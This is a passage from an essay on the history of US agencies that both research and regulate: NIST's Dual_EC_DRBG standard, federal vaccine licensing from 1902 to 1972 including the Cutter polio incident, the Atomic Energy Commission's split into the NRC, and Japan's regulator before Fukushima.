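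Much of what outsiders know about these decisions comes from a review by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), which published individual reports by seven outside experts. One of the experts, the cryptographer Bart Preneel, recounts that NIST staff asked in 2004 where the constants came from and were told that the NSA had said not to talk about it. By 2005 members of the committee drafting the standard knew that the constants could hide a trapdoor.

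NIST had good reasons to listen to the NSA. The law required it to consult the agency, whose advice had often been valuable. In the 1970s the NSA had helped strengthen an encryption standard against a form of attack that outside researchers had not yet discovered, although it had also pressed for a shorter, weaker key. But when NIST was considering Dual_EC_DRBG, it had no expert in elliptic curves on its staff. Its few cryptographers were busy with several projects and concentrated on the generators they understood best.

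The way the standard was developed made this worse. Work began in X9, a private standards committee for the financial industry whose members included NIST and the NSA. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist who took part in the review, observed that such committees work by compromise and often accept a harmless-looking proposal if one member wants it badly enough. NIST then copied too much of the committee's draft into its own standard without re-examining it. The NSA also argued that removing or changing the generator would hurt organisations that already used it, including the Defense Department.

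In 2007 the researchers Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson showed publicly how a trapdoor could work. NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone knew the secret number, and kept the generator. Users could create their own constants, but the standard advised against it, and products had to include the original ones to pass NIST's validation programme. More than 50 validated products contained the generator, and some versions of a widely sold encryption library used it by default. According to FCW's *Panel recommends NIST declare independence from NSA* (2014), however, experts' suspicions had kept it from wide use.

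In September 2013 news organisations published documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The documents described an NSA programme to insert weaknesses into commercial encryption and to influence standards. Within days NIST advised people to stop using the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG, and in April 2014 it removed the generator from its draft standard.

The reviewers differed on how much this proved. Felten thought it "highly likely" that the NSA had created a trapdoor, but thought NIST had believed in good faith that there was none. Steven Lipner of Microsoft saw no clear sign in what NIST told the reviewers of a deliberate attempt to weaken the generator. Preneel thought the available evidence could not settle whether NIST had been complicit. NIST's staff admitted that they had asked whether the generator contained a trapdoor, when they should have asked whether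 to publish a standard that could contain one.

### What the review recommended

NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers and document its decisions openly. The committee said NIST could still ask the NSA for advice but had to be able to assess and reject that advice. It also urged NIST's leaders to seek changes to the consultation requirement wherever it prevented independent work. During the review, NIST said it had begun requiring acknowledgment of every NSA contribution in its standards.

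The committee also favoured open competitions where appropriate. NIST had used one to choose the Advanced Encryption Standard, which it published in 2001. Cryptographers from around the world submitted designs and tried to break one another's, so nobody had to rely on one agency's assurances. But competitions are slow and expensive, and Preneel doubted that NIST could run one for every standard. He also warned that NIST was publishing more documents than outside experts had time to check.

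### A political superior and a better-informed partner

Weeks's intervention was easy to see. Newspapers reported Astin's dismissal within a week, and even scientists who knew nothing about batteries could tell that something was wrong. The NSA's influence was harder to see because it looked like ordinary help from a colleague. Cryptographers warned about the standard early, but NIST did not act until the leak, seven years after publishing it.

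Legal protection for the director's job would have helped Astin, but it would not have prevented NIST's mistake with Dual_EC_DRBG, because nobody needed to threaten NIST's leaders. More expert staff might have prevented that mistake, but the Bureau already had some of the country's best battery scientists when Weeks dismissed Astin. Enforcement powers would not obviously have helped in either case. Ritchie would have had even more reason to attack the Bureau if it could have banned AD-X2 itself, though he would probably also have had a right to a hearing.

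Outside scientists were able to protect the Bureau in 1953 mainly because Weeks needed their cooperation and the government needed its weapons designers. The cryptographers who criticised Dual_EC_DRBG had no such leverage over NIST. They could only warn people not to use the algorithm, but their warnings probably limited the damage.

The Bureau could also show its evidence. It had used controls and hidden which batteries were treated, and other scientists could repeat the work. NIST could not show where P and Q came from because it did not know. Felten pointed out that NIST could easily have generated new constants at a public ceremony, using a random procedure already described in the standard's appendix.

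## Vaccines: a research institute that also licensed products, 1902–1972

From 1902, the federal Hygienic Laboratory, which later grew into the National Institutes of Health (NIH), both studied vaccines and controlled which companies could sell them. It could act on its own test results, unlike the Bureau of Standards, which found AD-X2 useless but had to leave the response to other agencies. The laboratory held its licensing power for seventy years and was often reluctant to use it.

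### The Biologics Control Act of 1902

In the 1890s doctors began treating diphtheria with antitoxin. Makers injected horses with diphtheria toxin, waited for them to produce substances that neutralised it, and bottled the serum from their blood. In the autumn of 1901 the St. Louis health department distributed untested serum from a horse with tetanus, and 13 children died. That same autumn, 11 people in Camden, New Jersey, died of tetanus after smallpox vaccination. Many doctors suspected the vaccine, but investigators never proved that it was contaminated.

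The large manufacturers wanted federal regulation, partly because governments might otherwise take over the whole business. Several cities and states already made their own antitoxin or vaccine, and the deaths had strengthened the case for a takeover. Strict rules would also be hard for small competitors to meet. Parke-Davis, a Detroit company, told officials that the regulations "cannot be too stringent for us". Congress passed the Biologics Control Act in a few months, without hearings or a recorded vote.

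The Act covered vaccines, serums, antitoxins and similar products, now called biologics. A company that sold them across state lines had to hold a licence, renew it every year and admit inspectors. The Public Health Service could suspend or revoke the licence. It assigned the inspections and tests to its Hygienic Laboratory, a small bacteriology laboratory founded in 1887.

The laboratory soon used its research to supply standards that the Act had left out. Doctors needed to know how strong a bottle of antitoxin was, so from 1905 the laboratory sent manufacturers a reference antitoxin. Manufacturers compared their product with the reference by mixing toxin with different amounts of antitoxin and injecting the mixtures into guinea pigs.

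But the Act did not clearly allow the Service to refuse to license a product because it did not work. Officials feared putting a government licence number on worthless medicines, so they interpreted the law narrowly and left whole classes of products unlicensed. In 1919 they began requiring new biologics to be effective, but their superiors still refused to extend licensing to hormones. In 1941 the Surgeon General, who headed the Service, argued successfully that another agency should test insulin. Senior officials seem to have preferred research to policing. In 1939 the head of biologics control wrote that the laboratory enforced the law "almost altogether by negotiation".

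### How formaldehyde was supposed to make polio vaccine safe

Polio is a viral infection that usually causes mild symptoms or none, but sometimes causes paralysis or death. Jonas Salk, a researcher at the University of Pittsburgh, developed a vaccine from three strains of poliovirus. Manufacturers grew the virus in monkey kidney cells, filtered out the cell debris and added formaldehyde. The formaldehyde had to stop the virus from reproducing but leave enough of its structure intact for the immune system to recognise.

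Salk believed that formaldehyde destroyed the same fraction of the remaining virus in each equal period of time. If so, the amount left after time t is

N = N0 × 10^(−t/D)

where N0 is the starting amount and D is the time needed to destroy nine-tenths of it. Suppose each millilitre starts with 10 million live particles and D is 12 hours. After three and a half days, one particle is left per millilitre, which a laboratory can still measure. After seven days, there should be only one in 10 million millilitres. Nobody can test that much vaccine, so the maker has to plot the early measurements and assume that the line stays straight.

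The line did not always stay straight, most likely because some virus was inside clumps or scraps of cell debris, where formaldehyde reached it slowly. In the example above, if one particle in a billion survives this way, a seven-day treatment leaves one live particle per 100 millilitres, 100,000 times as many as the formula predicts. With one-millilitre doses, about one child in a hundred would receive live virus. A test of 50 millilitres would miss the contamination about 60 per cent of the time, and a test of 500 millilitres less than 1 per cent of the time.

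Cutter Laboratories, a family company in Berkeley, California, used glass filters that probably let more debris through than Salk's did. It also stored some filtered virus before treating it, which gave particles more time to clump. But the problem extended beyond Cutter. *The Cutter Incident* (Treanor, 2006), a review of Paul Offit's history of the episode, notes that manufacturers did not fully understand the inactivation procedure. *Salk Vaccine*, a June 1955 press report, quotes the Public Health Service's finding that live virus "not infrequently" remained after the treatment should have finished.

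### What NIH tested and what it left to manufacturers

In 1954 more than 400,000 children received Salk's vaccine in a trial. The manufacturer, Salk's laboratory and NIH each tested every batch, and manufacturers had to make several safe batches in a row. On 12 April 1955 the trial's organisers announced that the vaccine worked. An expert committee met that afternoon for less than three hours, and the government licensed five manufacturers, including Cutter, the same day.

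The rules for commercial vaccine were looser than those for the trial, and TIME reported in 1955 that testing was a big difference between the two vaccines. For commercial vaccine, NIH relied mainly on manufacturers' own tests. It read their records and checked some batches itself, but a company could throw away a batch that contained live virus and sell the next one without reporting the failure. Cutter had discarded several such batches. If NIH had known, it would have had good reason to suspect that Cutter's process was unreliable and that its tests might be missing other bad batches.

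In 1954 Bernice Eddy, a scientist in NIH's Laboratory of Biologics Control, injected monkeys with samples of Cutter's vaccine, and some became paralysed. She reported this to her superiors and sent them photographs, but they did not stop the licence. Research and licensing were in the same small laboratory, so a boundary between two agencies cannot explain the failure.

In late April, doctors in California and Idaho began reporting paralysis in vaccinated children. The paralysis often started in the injected arm, which is uncommon in natural polio. On 27 April the Surgeon General asked Cutter to recall its vaccine, and the company agreed at once. On 7 May he recommended suspending all polio vaccination while his staff reviewed every manufacturer. Vaccination resumed in stages later that month.

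### Counting the victims

According to TIME, the official report of August 1955 estimated that 401,000 children had received Cutter vaccine. It counted 79 cases of polio among them and 90 among people in contact with them. Six of the 17 batches had caused abnormally high numbers of cases. The report blamed both Cutter's vaccine and the government's safety tests.

The count later rose to more than 260 cases, according to *Science and the Regulation of Biological Products* (2002), a history by today's regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* reports 164 people severely paralysed and 10 dead, and estimates that 120,000 doses were contaminated and at least 220,000 people were exposed, including 100,000 who lived with vaccinated children. *Current and next-generation formulation strategies for inactivated polio vaccines*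 treats the 220,000 as infections, but nobody could have counted these directly because most polio infections go unnoticed.

Canada kept vaccinating throughout. Its federal laboratory tested each batch after the manufacturer had, and no similar outbreak occurred. That supports double testing, though Canada also had only one manufacturer, Connaught Laboratories, which had grown much of the virus for the American trial. In the United States, a few cases also followed vaccine from a second company, Wyeth, so the problem was not limited to one careless firm. In 1958 a California jury found that Cutter had not been negligent, but held it liable because it had sold an unsafe product.

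### The Division of Biologics Standards

In 1955 the government rewrote the rules for polio vaccine. Manufacturers had to filter the virus again partway through the formaldehyde treatment, to remove clumps that had formed since the first filtration. They had to test larger samples and report every batch, including failures. NIH also adopted a more sensitive monkey test, in which the animals received cortisone to weaken their resistance to infection.

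In June 1955 NIH moved its biologics laboratory out of one of its research institutes and made it the separate Division of Biologics Standards. *Intramural Contributions, 1887-1987*, an official history (Greenwald and Harden 1987), links the change to the extra scientists and space that the new tests required. The Division still combined research with licensing.

Because the laboratory did its own research, it could help develop the tests it needed instead of waiting for others to invent them. Its best work was on whooping cough vaccine, whose strength nobody had been able to measure reliably for years. In the 1940s Margaret Pittman, an NIH bacteriologist, helped turn an experiment into a standard test, in which staff vaccinated mice, injected live whooping cough bacteria into their brains and counted the survivors. The laboratory made a minimum strength compulsory in 1949 and set it at 12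 units for a full course in 1953. British trials later found that 12 units protected about 85 per cent of children exposed to the disease at home.

The Division's scientists also developed products. In 1966 Harry Meyer and Paul Parkman reported an experimental vaccine against rubella, or German measles, which had caused birth defects in about 20,000 American babies in an epidemic that began in 1964. They gave it to 34 children, none of whom infected unvaccinated playmates. The research was valuable, but it put the Division in the awkward position of judging companies' rubella vaccines while its own staff had a scientific stake in one.

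Around 1960 Eddy also showed that extracts of monkey kidney cells, like those used to grow poliovirus, caused tumours in hamsters. The cause was a monkey virus now called SV40, which had contaminated polio vaccine given to millions of people. Her superiors doubted her results and later took her off vaccine testing. From 1961 the government required new batches to be free of SV40 but let manufacturers sell their existing stock. Later studies have not established whether the virus caused cancer in people.

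### J. Anthony Morris and the weak influenza vaccines

J. Anthony Morris, who tested influenza vaccines at the Division, came to believe that they were often too weak and did little good. His superiors gradually took away his staff and laboratory until he had only a small office and a telephone, according to The Harvard Crimson. Morris filed a grievance and took his complaints to Congress with the help of James Turner, a consumer lawyer. In June 1971 Senator Abraham Ribicoff, who chaired a subcommittee on government organisation, asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, to investigate.

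GAO's *Problems Involving The Effectiveness Of Vaccines*, published in 1972, examined 221 batches of influenza vaccine that the Division had released between 1966 and 1968. Each had to match the strength of a reference vaccine, with a few exceptions for particular strains. The manufacturers' own tests showed that 115 batches had failed, and the Division's tests found another 15, so at least 130 batches, or 59 per cent, were below standard on one test or the other. The Division's staff had recorded 82 of the 115 batches that failed the manufacturers' tests as satisfactory.

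One batch contained three strains of virus. The manufacturer measured their strengths at 100, 171 and 149 per cent of the reference, while the Division got 0.8, 15 and 12 per cent. The Division released the batch on the manufacturer's figures. Under its instructions, the Division's own tests were meant to check whether manufacturers could test properly, and were not grounds for rejecting a batch. But such a large disagreement was surely a reason to doubt the manufacturer's test, or the Division's, before the vaccine was sold.

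The Division had a scientific defence. Its test, which involved vaccinating mice and then infecting them, gave erratic results, and staff had stopped applying the standard strictly. In late 1968 it switched to a more reliable test that measured how strongly the virus clumped red blood cells. But when the laboratory chief used the new test on 55 of the batches that manufacturers had reported as weak, 48 still failed. He had already warned the Division's director in July 1968 that "it would be sad" to let companies sell poor vaccine for another season.

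Even a full-strength influenza vaccine offered uncertain protection. The Division estimated that the vaccines were 50 to 60 per cent effective, but officials at the government's disease control centre had put the figure at 20 to 25 per cent at best in 1964. Weak batches reduced protection further, and the people who received them had no way to know that they were weak.

### Powers the Division did not want

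GAO also asked why ineffective products were still on the market. Roderick Murray, the Division's director, said that most doctors did not consider 75 of the 263 licensed biologics effective. Many of these were bacterial vaccines for colds, sinusitis and similar complaints, and they could cause side effects such as fever. The Division had licensed all 75 before 1962, when Congress amended the drug laws to require proof of effectiveness.

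The health department's lawyers thought that the 1962 amendment also covered biologics and that the department could delegate the necessary powers to NIH. Murray disagreed and asked for new legislation instead. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already enforced the amendment for other drugs, and some people wanted it to absorb the Division. Murray also worried that asking for the powers would give them an opening, and in 1969 he wrote that he was "quite reluctant to request such a delegation."

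So the Division failed to use one power it had and avoided asking for another. More research would have helped with the unreliable mouse test, but the Division already knew that many batches were weak and that many products had little support among doctors. It needed managers willing to reject vaccine and upset the companies they usually cooperated with.

Some improvement came before any reorganisation. Manufacturers submitted only one weak batch in 1969 and 1970, and GAO found no sign that the Division had released it. The new test and better manufacturing may explain this, but so may an easier standard, which required vaccines to have only 75 per cent of the reference strength in 1969 and 80 per cent in 1970.

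### The move to the FDA

In February 1972 the health secretary, Elliot Richardson, gave NIH the power to demand proof of effectiveness. That summer he moved the whole Division to the FDA, where it became the Bureau of Biologics. NIH and the FDA belonged to the same department, so he did not need a new law. Meyer, the rubella researcher, became the Bureau's director. The Bureau took over the Division's scientists and laboratories along with its licensing work, but they remained in buildings on the NIH campus.

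The reform therefore kept research and regulation together but put them under an agency that mainly did enforcement. NIH again became mainly a research institution, though within four years it was writing safety rules for gene splicing.

The FDA soon appointed panels of outside experts to review the effectiveness of older biologics, and manufacturers withdrew many of these products. GAO later examined vaccine for the 1976 swine flu campaign and found that all the vaccine released had ultimately met the FDA's standards for strength and safety. This contrasts clearly with the 1960s, but the campaign was under unusual public scrutiny, and the batches had started to improve before the transfer.

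The move to the FDA did not solve every problem. GAO's *Answers to Questions on Selected FDA Bureau of Biologics' Regulation Activities* (1980) found that the Bureau was still held back by a weak scientific understanding of vaccines and allergy products, the difficulty of running good trials, and the number of products on the market. A grievance panel had reinstated Morris in 1972 and criticised the Division for harassing him, but the FDA dismissed him in July 1976, accusing him of insubordination, after he had spoken out against the swine flu campaign. Whatever the merits of that charge, the move had not made it much easier for an insider to challenge official policy.

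### The scientist who is also a reviewer

The Bureau's successor, the Center for Biologics Evaluation and Research, still employs scientists who both run their own experiments and review companies' applications. The argument for combining these jobs is strongest for products made from living cells. Two batches of a simple chemical drug can be almost identical, but a small change in how a company grows a virus may alter the vaccine in ways that standard tests miss. A reviewer who has grown viruses is more likely to ask about the filters or the storage time, and can also develop a new test when a danger appears.

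The main objection to combining research and reviewing is that each distracts from the other. A scientist absorbed in an experiment may treat reviewing as a chore, as some people at the old Division apparently did. A trade newsletter wrote in 1972 that its scientists looked down on FDA enforcement staff as "cops". Since 1992, the pressure has tended to favor reviewing over research. Companies pay fees that help fund the FDA's reviews, and in return the agency works to deadlines. Experiments have no such deadlines, so they are easier to postpone.

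A reviewer may also favour a theory, method or product from their own laboratory. The agency can reduce this risk by assigning the application to someone else, but in a narrow field there may be few others who understand it.

In its written history, the FDA praises combining research with regulation and gives good examples of useful work, but it does not compare reviewers who do research with those who don't. Most of the FDA's reviewers of ordinary drugs have no laboratory, so the arrangement is not essential for every kind of product. Its benefits probably depend on how much reviewers need to know about manufacturing and whether managers protect time for both jobs.

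### Britain's biological standards institute

Britain originally kept the two jobs further apart. Under a law of 1925, health ministers licensed manufacturers, while scientists at the Medical Research Council, the government's main funder of medical research, maintained the standards and tested products. After the Cutter incident, British manufacturers replaced Salk's most dangerous strain of poliovirus with a milder one, and the Council's laboratory tested batches before release. Vaccination began in 1956, a year later than in the United States, and supplies were short at first. The delay protected British children from Cutter's mistake but left many exposed to natural polio for longer.

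In the 1970s the standards work moved to a separate National Institute for Biological Standards and Control. The institute prepares most of the World Health Organization's reference materials for biologics. It also tests batches of vaccines, including Covid-19 vaccines, before doctors can use them. It became part of a public health agency in 2009 and joined the medicines regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, in 2013.

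Britain thus brought its vaccine laboratory into the regulator about forty years after the United States did. But British laboratory scientists mainly develop standards and test batches, while other staff assess companies' applications. This avoids asking one person to do two demanding jobs, but the regulator must make sure that worrying laboratory results reach the people deciding on the licence. Neither country has had another failure of polio vaccine inactivation on the scale of 1955, so their safety records offer little basis for choosing between the two arrangements.

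## Atomic energy: one agency divided in two, 1946–2026

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both researched and licensed nuclear technology, as the government's vaccine laboratory did with vaccines, but it also had a duty to make the technology succeed. From 1954 it built nuclear weapons, ran national laboratories, helped companies develop nuclear power and decided whether their reactors were safe enough to run. Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave the safety work to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The split is probably the best-known attempt to end a dual mandate, but since 2024 Congress and the White House have pushed the NRC back towards helping the industry grow.

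### Weapons, research, promotion and licensing

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 transferred control of nuclear energy from the Army to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), led by five civilian commissioners. *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984) describes how the government owned all the material that could fuel a bomb or a reactor, along with the plants that made it, and there were no private reactors to license. The AEC's main task was to produce that material and turn it into weapons, and peaceful uses came second.

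A second Act, in 1954, let companies own reactors under licence from the AEC and made the AEC responsible for encouraging companies to build them. The AEC shared the cost of some early power stations, and in 1957 Congress limited what owners would have to pay after an accident.

These duties soon conflicted over Fermi 1, a reactor that a group of utilities wanted to build in Michigan. In 1956 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, warned that too little was known to be sure the reactor would not endanger the public. According to *U.S. Federal Oversight of Nuclear Reactors by NRC, DOE, and DoD* (Ponangi and Lutz, 2025), the AEC withheld this warning from Michigan's governor and from the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the agency for Congress. The AEC's chairman attended the groundbreaking while the agency was still reviewing the licence application.

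In 1957 Congress made the AEC hold public hearings on construction permits and publish the safeguards committee's reports. The Joint Committee's staff also considered splitting the agency but thought it was too early, and the AEC came to the same view in 1961. That year it gave its regulatory staff their own director. But research on reactor safety stayed with the people developing new reactors.

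### What emergency cooling has to do

A large reactor of about 1970 held roughly 100 tons of uranium oxide in tens of thousands of thin metal tubes, called cladding. Water flowed past the tubes at high pressure, carried off the heat and kept the cladding at about 600°F. If a large pipe broke, much of the water would flash into steam and rush out. The chain reaction would stop, because it needs the water to slow down neutrons, but radioactive material in the fuel would keep giving off heat. In a reactor that had been producing 3,000 megawatts of heat, this leftover heat would be about 180 megawatts at first and still more than 30 an hour later, enough to boil away about 13 kilograms of water a second.

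The emergency core cooling system has to get water back around the fuel within a minute or so. In the most common American design, tanks under gas pressure empty into the reactor when the reactor's pressure drops, and pumps then take over. If the system fails, the cladding swells, cracks and reacts with the steam, which produces hydrogen and more heat, and the fuel melts. A 1957 study for the AEC estimated that an accident in which both the cooling and the containment building failed could kill 3,400 people, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. By 1970 companies were building much larger reactors.

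The AEC at first relied mainly on the containment building. In 1966 it realised that a molten core might escape from the building, which made emergency cooling the last defence (Walker 1992, *Containing the Atom*). But nobody had tested the cooling system under realistic accident conditions.

### The tests of 1970–71

The AEC was building a small reactor in Idaho, LOFT (Loss-of-Fluid Test), for this purpose, but the project was years late. Milton Shaw, who ran the AEC's reactor development division, controlled the money. His superiors and the Joint Committee wanted rapid progress on the breeder, a reactor that makes more fuel than it uses, and the budget office refused large increases. Spending on safety research for ordinary water-cooled reactors fell from more than $30 million a year in the mid-1960s to about $23 million between 1968 and 1971. The AEC's licensing staff and the safeguards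 committee both wanted more of this research, but neither could make Shaw pay for it.

In November and December 1970, researchers in Idaho ran four small tests with an electrically heated core nine inches long, a sixteenth of the real length. They let the cooling water escape through a break and then injected emergency water. Steam pressure kept the emergency water away from the core, and about 90 per cent of it ran out through the same break. The apparatus was a poor model of a real reactor, partly because it had one cooling loop, while commercial reactors had two to four. But the computer programs used to simulate emergency cooling had not predicted the result, and manufacturers relied on similar programs to show that their reactors were safe.

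Scientists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee found that the cladding might swell by more than 100 per cent and block the water's path. Industry tests had suggested that it would swell by no more than 60 per cent. Manufacturers thought that cladding would survive up to 2,700°F, but in the Oak Ridge tests it became brittle after two minutes at 2,500°F, or 35 minutes at 1,950°F. In June 1971 the AEC stopped paying for these experiments.

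The AEC tried to keep the results from the public and, at first, from the Joint Committee. Stephen Hanauer, an engineer who led an internal review of emergency cooling, learned that the Idaho researchers had dismantled their apparatus and had no money to reassemble it. Eight of the twelve people working on tests to support LOFT were about to lose their jobs.

The *Washington Post* reported the Idaho tests in May 1971. The next month the AEC issued interim criteria without waiting for Hanauer's final report. Owners had to show by calculation that the cladding would stay below 2,300°F after a pipe break, assuming that a quarter to a third of the emergency water would be lost. A few reactors would have to cut power, by an estimated 7 or 8 per cent at Turkey Point in Florida. Walker concludes that the AEC hurried mainly for political reasons, because it wanted to reassure the public and keep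 licensing on schedule.

### What the AEC's own experts said

Local groups challenged the interim criteria at licensing hearings around the country. To avoid repeating the argument over every reactor, the AEC opened a national hearing in January 1972. The main technical critics were Daniel Ford, an economist in his twenties, and Henry Kendall, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, both from the Union of Concerned Scientists. Ford and Kendall (1974) note that AEC employees made up the hearing board.

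*Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety*, an account written soon afterwards and sympathetic to the critics, quotes much of the testimony. Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar, two AEC regulators, had warned before the criteria came out that the computer programs were too uncertain to base licensing on. Colmar called the criteria "a triumph of hope over reason". The AEC had moved Rosen to an advisory post that January.

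Norman Lauben, a member of Hanauer's group, testified that if one variable in the calculations were 20 per cent lower, a system that met the criteria might not prevent a meltdown. Other witnesses said that an error of that size was within the measurement uncertainty. Hanauer disagreed with Lauben's conclusion but admitted that Lauben understood that part of the problem better than he did.

A simplified example shows why 20 per cent could matter. Suppose the cladding gives off heat at a steady rate and a program predicts that it will settle at 2,200°F, in steam at 300°F. The 1,900-degree difference drives the heat out. If the steam actually carries heat away 20 per cent less readily, the difference must grow to 1,900/0.8, or 2,375 degrees. The cladding then reaches 2,675°F, well over the limit.

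Philip Rittenhouse, the Oak Ridge scientist whose cladding work the AEC had cut off, read out the names of 28 colleagues in the AEC and its laboratories who shared his doubts. Curtis Haire, who managed safety research in Idaho for a contractor, said Shaw's office had made his staff remove nearly all discussion of what the tests meant for real reactors. Shaw accepted the word "censoring" but said reports should contain facts and not speculation. Haire later lost his management post.

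The AEC did have a case. An August 1973 article in Physics Today argued that computer simulations, checked against many kinds of experiment, gave good assurance that emergency cooling would work. Large pipe breaks were also very unlikely, and the regulatory staff had built several pessimistic assumptions into the criteria. But in autumn 1972, while the hearing was still going on, the AEC told local licensing boards to disregard the issue and proceed with 17 new plants.

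In December 1973 the commissioners adopted slightly stricter criteria that the AEC's staff had proposed. They lowered the temperature limit to 2,200°F and limited the share of the cladding's thickness that could oxidise to 17 per cent. Most manufacturers had wanted looser criteria than those of 1971. Kendall dismissed the changes as largely cosmetic, because the experiments that could settle the question had still not been done.

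The AEC had capable researchers and the legal power to act on their findings. But a division that mainly wanted to build breeder reactors controlled the safety budget and edited the researchers' reports. The regulators who oversaw reactor owners had very little authority over the research they needed to judge them.

### The 1974 Act and a research office for the regulator

In May 1973 the AEC's new chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, took research on the safety of water-cooled reactors away from Shaw, who resigned soon afterwards. By then the AEC's own director of regulation supported a full separation. President Nixon also wanted a single agency for energy research, and the Arab oil embargo that autumn made the need for one more urgent.

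The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 split the Atomic Energy Commission in two. Reactor development, nuclear weapons and the laboratories went to a new research agency, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977. Licensing and inspection went to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an independent commission that opened in January 1975.

The Act separated regulation from promotion, and it also brought regulation closer to research by giving the NRC its own Office of Nuclear Regulatory Research. The office had no large laboratories, so it commissioned experiments, mostly at the national laboratories. But regulators could now choose what to study and publish the results without asking a reactor developer for permission.

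The new office took over the LOFT project. In December 1978, eight years after the small Idaho tests, researchers simulated a large pipe break in the LOFT reactor with nuclear fuel in place. The cladding stayed below 1,000°F because water returned to the core sooner than expected. After another decade of research, the NRC changed its rule in 1988 to let owners use more realistic calculations, with an allowance for uncertainty. The AEC's engineers had mostly been right that emergency cooling would work, although critics had correctly objected that nobody had yet shown it.

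### Did separation make reactors safer?

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and water slowly escaped from the reactor. The emergency cooling started automatically, but the operators mistakenly thought the reactor had too much water and cut the flow. About half of the core melted. The containment held in most of the radioactivity. The hearings of 1972–73 had concentrated on large pipe breaks, but this accident was a small leak made worse by human error.

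The NRC had missed a warning in September 1977, when a similar valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and the operators there also cut off emergency cooling too early. They recovered in time, but neither the manufacturer nor the NRC made sure that other plants learned from the incident. The presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident, chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny, found that some of the AEC's old promotional outlook still influenced the NRC. This is not very surprising, since four of the first five NRC commissioners had AEC experience (Geiger 2026, *The transformation of the NRC*).

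Another case at Davis-Besse is harder to blame on former AEC staff. In late 2001 the NRC let the owner postpone an inspection by several weeks. When workers inspected the reactor in 2002, they found that acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in its lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to save the owner money.

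American reactors became more reliable. They produced 56 per cent of their maximum possible output in 1980 and about 90 per cent in 2002, and emergency shutdowns became far less frequent. Most of the improvement came after Three Mile Island, when the NRC tightened its rules and the industry set up its own inspection body, so the 1975 split probably explains only part of it. Comparing the AEC's safety record with the NRC's also shows little, because major accidents are so rare.

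### The argument against a safety-only regulator

Jack Devanney, an engineer who writes about nuclear power, thinks Congress got it right in 1954. He says someone has to weigh the harm from reactors against the benefit of cheap electricity. If an agency considers only safety and has the final say, it has no reason to stop adding requirements, and it can ignore the harm from whatever people use instead. He recalls an Indonesian nuclear regulator who said that the problems of coal were not his concern. Devanney would prefer a system of compensation for victims to any regulator, but if there must be a regulator, he wants it to be responsible for providing the power as well.

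Markandya and Wilkinson (2007), in the *Lancet*, estimated that air pollution from European coal plants killed about 25 people for every terawatt-hour of electricity. A large reactor produces about 8 terawatt-hours a year. If a safety review delays one by a year and coal replaces its output, the extra pollution could kill about 200 people, whom a regulator counting only radiation deaths would overlook.

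Reactor orders also seem to fit his argument. According to the US Energy Information Administration, utilities ordered 38 reactors in 1972, 42 in 1973 and 28 in 1974. They ordered 4 in 1975, the NRC's first year, and 9 over the next three years. They eventually cancelled every reactor ordered after 1973.

But demand for electricity had changed just as suddenly. It had been growing by about 7 per cent a year, and a utility that expects this to continue has to nearly double its capacity in ten years. Sales stopped growing in 1974, after the oil embargo, and rose by only about a quarter over the decade to 1983. High interest rates made matters worse, because a reactor earns nothing while it is being built. Utilities also cancelled coal plants, which did not need a licence from the NRC. Orders for reactors had stopped by the time of the accident at Three Mile Island, so the accident cannot explain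 the collapse, but it did lead to costly changes in reactors still under construction.

Construction costs are better evidence for Devanney, though they began to rise long before the split. The table uses figures from the Congressional Budget Office's *Nuclear Power's Role in Generating Electricity* (2008), adjusted for inflation and excluding interest.

| Construction began | Plants | Average cost per unit of capacity (1966–67 = 1) |
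|---|---|---|
| 1966–67 | 11 | 1.0 |
| 1968–69 | 26 | 1.7 |
| 1970–71 | 12 | 2.3 |
| 1972–73 | 7 | 3.0 |
| 1974–75 | 14 | 3.8 |
| 1976–77 | 5 | 3.4 |

Companies finished many of the reactors in the middle rows under the NRC, so the table doesn't show exactly how much of the cost increase was due to each agency. New safety requirements account for some of it. But costs were already rising steeply for reactors begun in the late 1960s, when the AEC still both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Pressure for stricter rules came from test results, courts and local opponents, and the AEC faced it despite its duty to promote the industry.

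More recent experience suggests that new reactors face obstacles besides licensing. By 2025 the NRC had issued 14 combined licences to build and operate new reactors, according to Ponangi and Lutz, but companies had finished only two of them, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. These two entered service about seven years late, and their cost had more than doubled to over $30 billion.

Since the 1980s the NRC has generally had to show that a new requirement for existing plants is worth its cost, unless the plants need it for adequate protection. Congress could go further and make the NRC also count deaths from coal pollution. This would answer much of Devanney's objection without making the regulator responsible for the industry's growth.

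### Japan before and after Fukushima

Japan kept regulation and promotion together for much longer. From 2001 its Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which was responsible for energy supply and supported nuclear power. Devanney writes that Japan built some 60 reactors before the Fukushima accident, taking less than four years each on average, and that they provided its cheapest electricity.

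On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off the Fukushima Daiichi plant from the grid, and a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded most of its backup generators. Three reactor cores melted. The plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power, had designed its defences for waves of about 6 metres. Its engineers had calculated in 2008 that a wave could reach 15.7 metres, but the company did not tell NISA until four days before the disaster.

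NISA could have acted without that figure. In 2012 an investigation for Japan's parliament found that the agency had known since 2006 that a tsunami higher than the plant's ground level could cut off all power, but had not made the company fix the problem. The investigators called the accident "manmade" and said that the industry had captured its regulators. In July 2011 another utility disclosed that NISA had asked it to recruit people to speak in favour of nuclear power at a public meeting in 2007.

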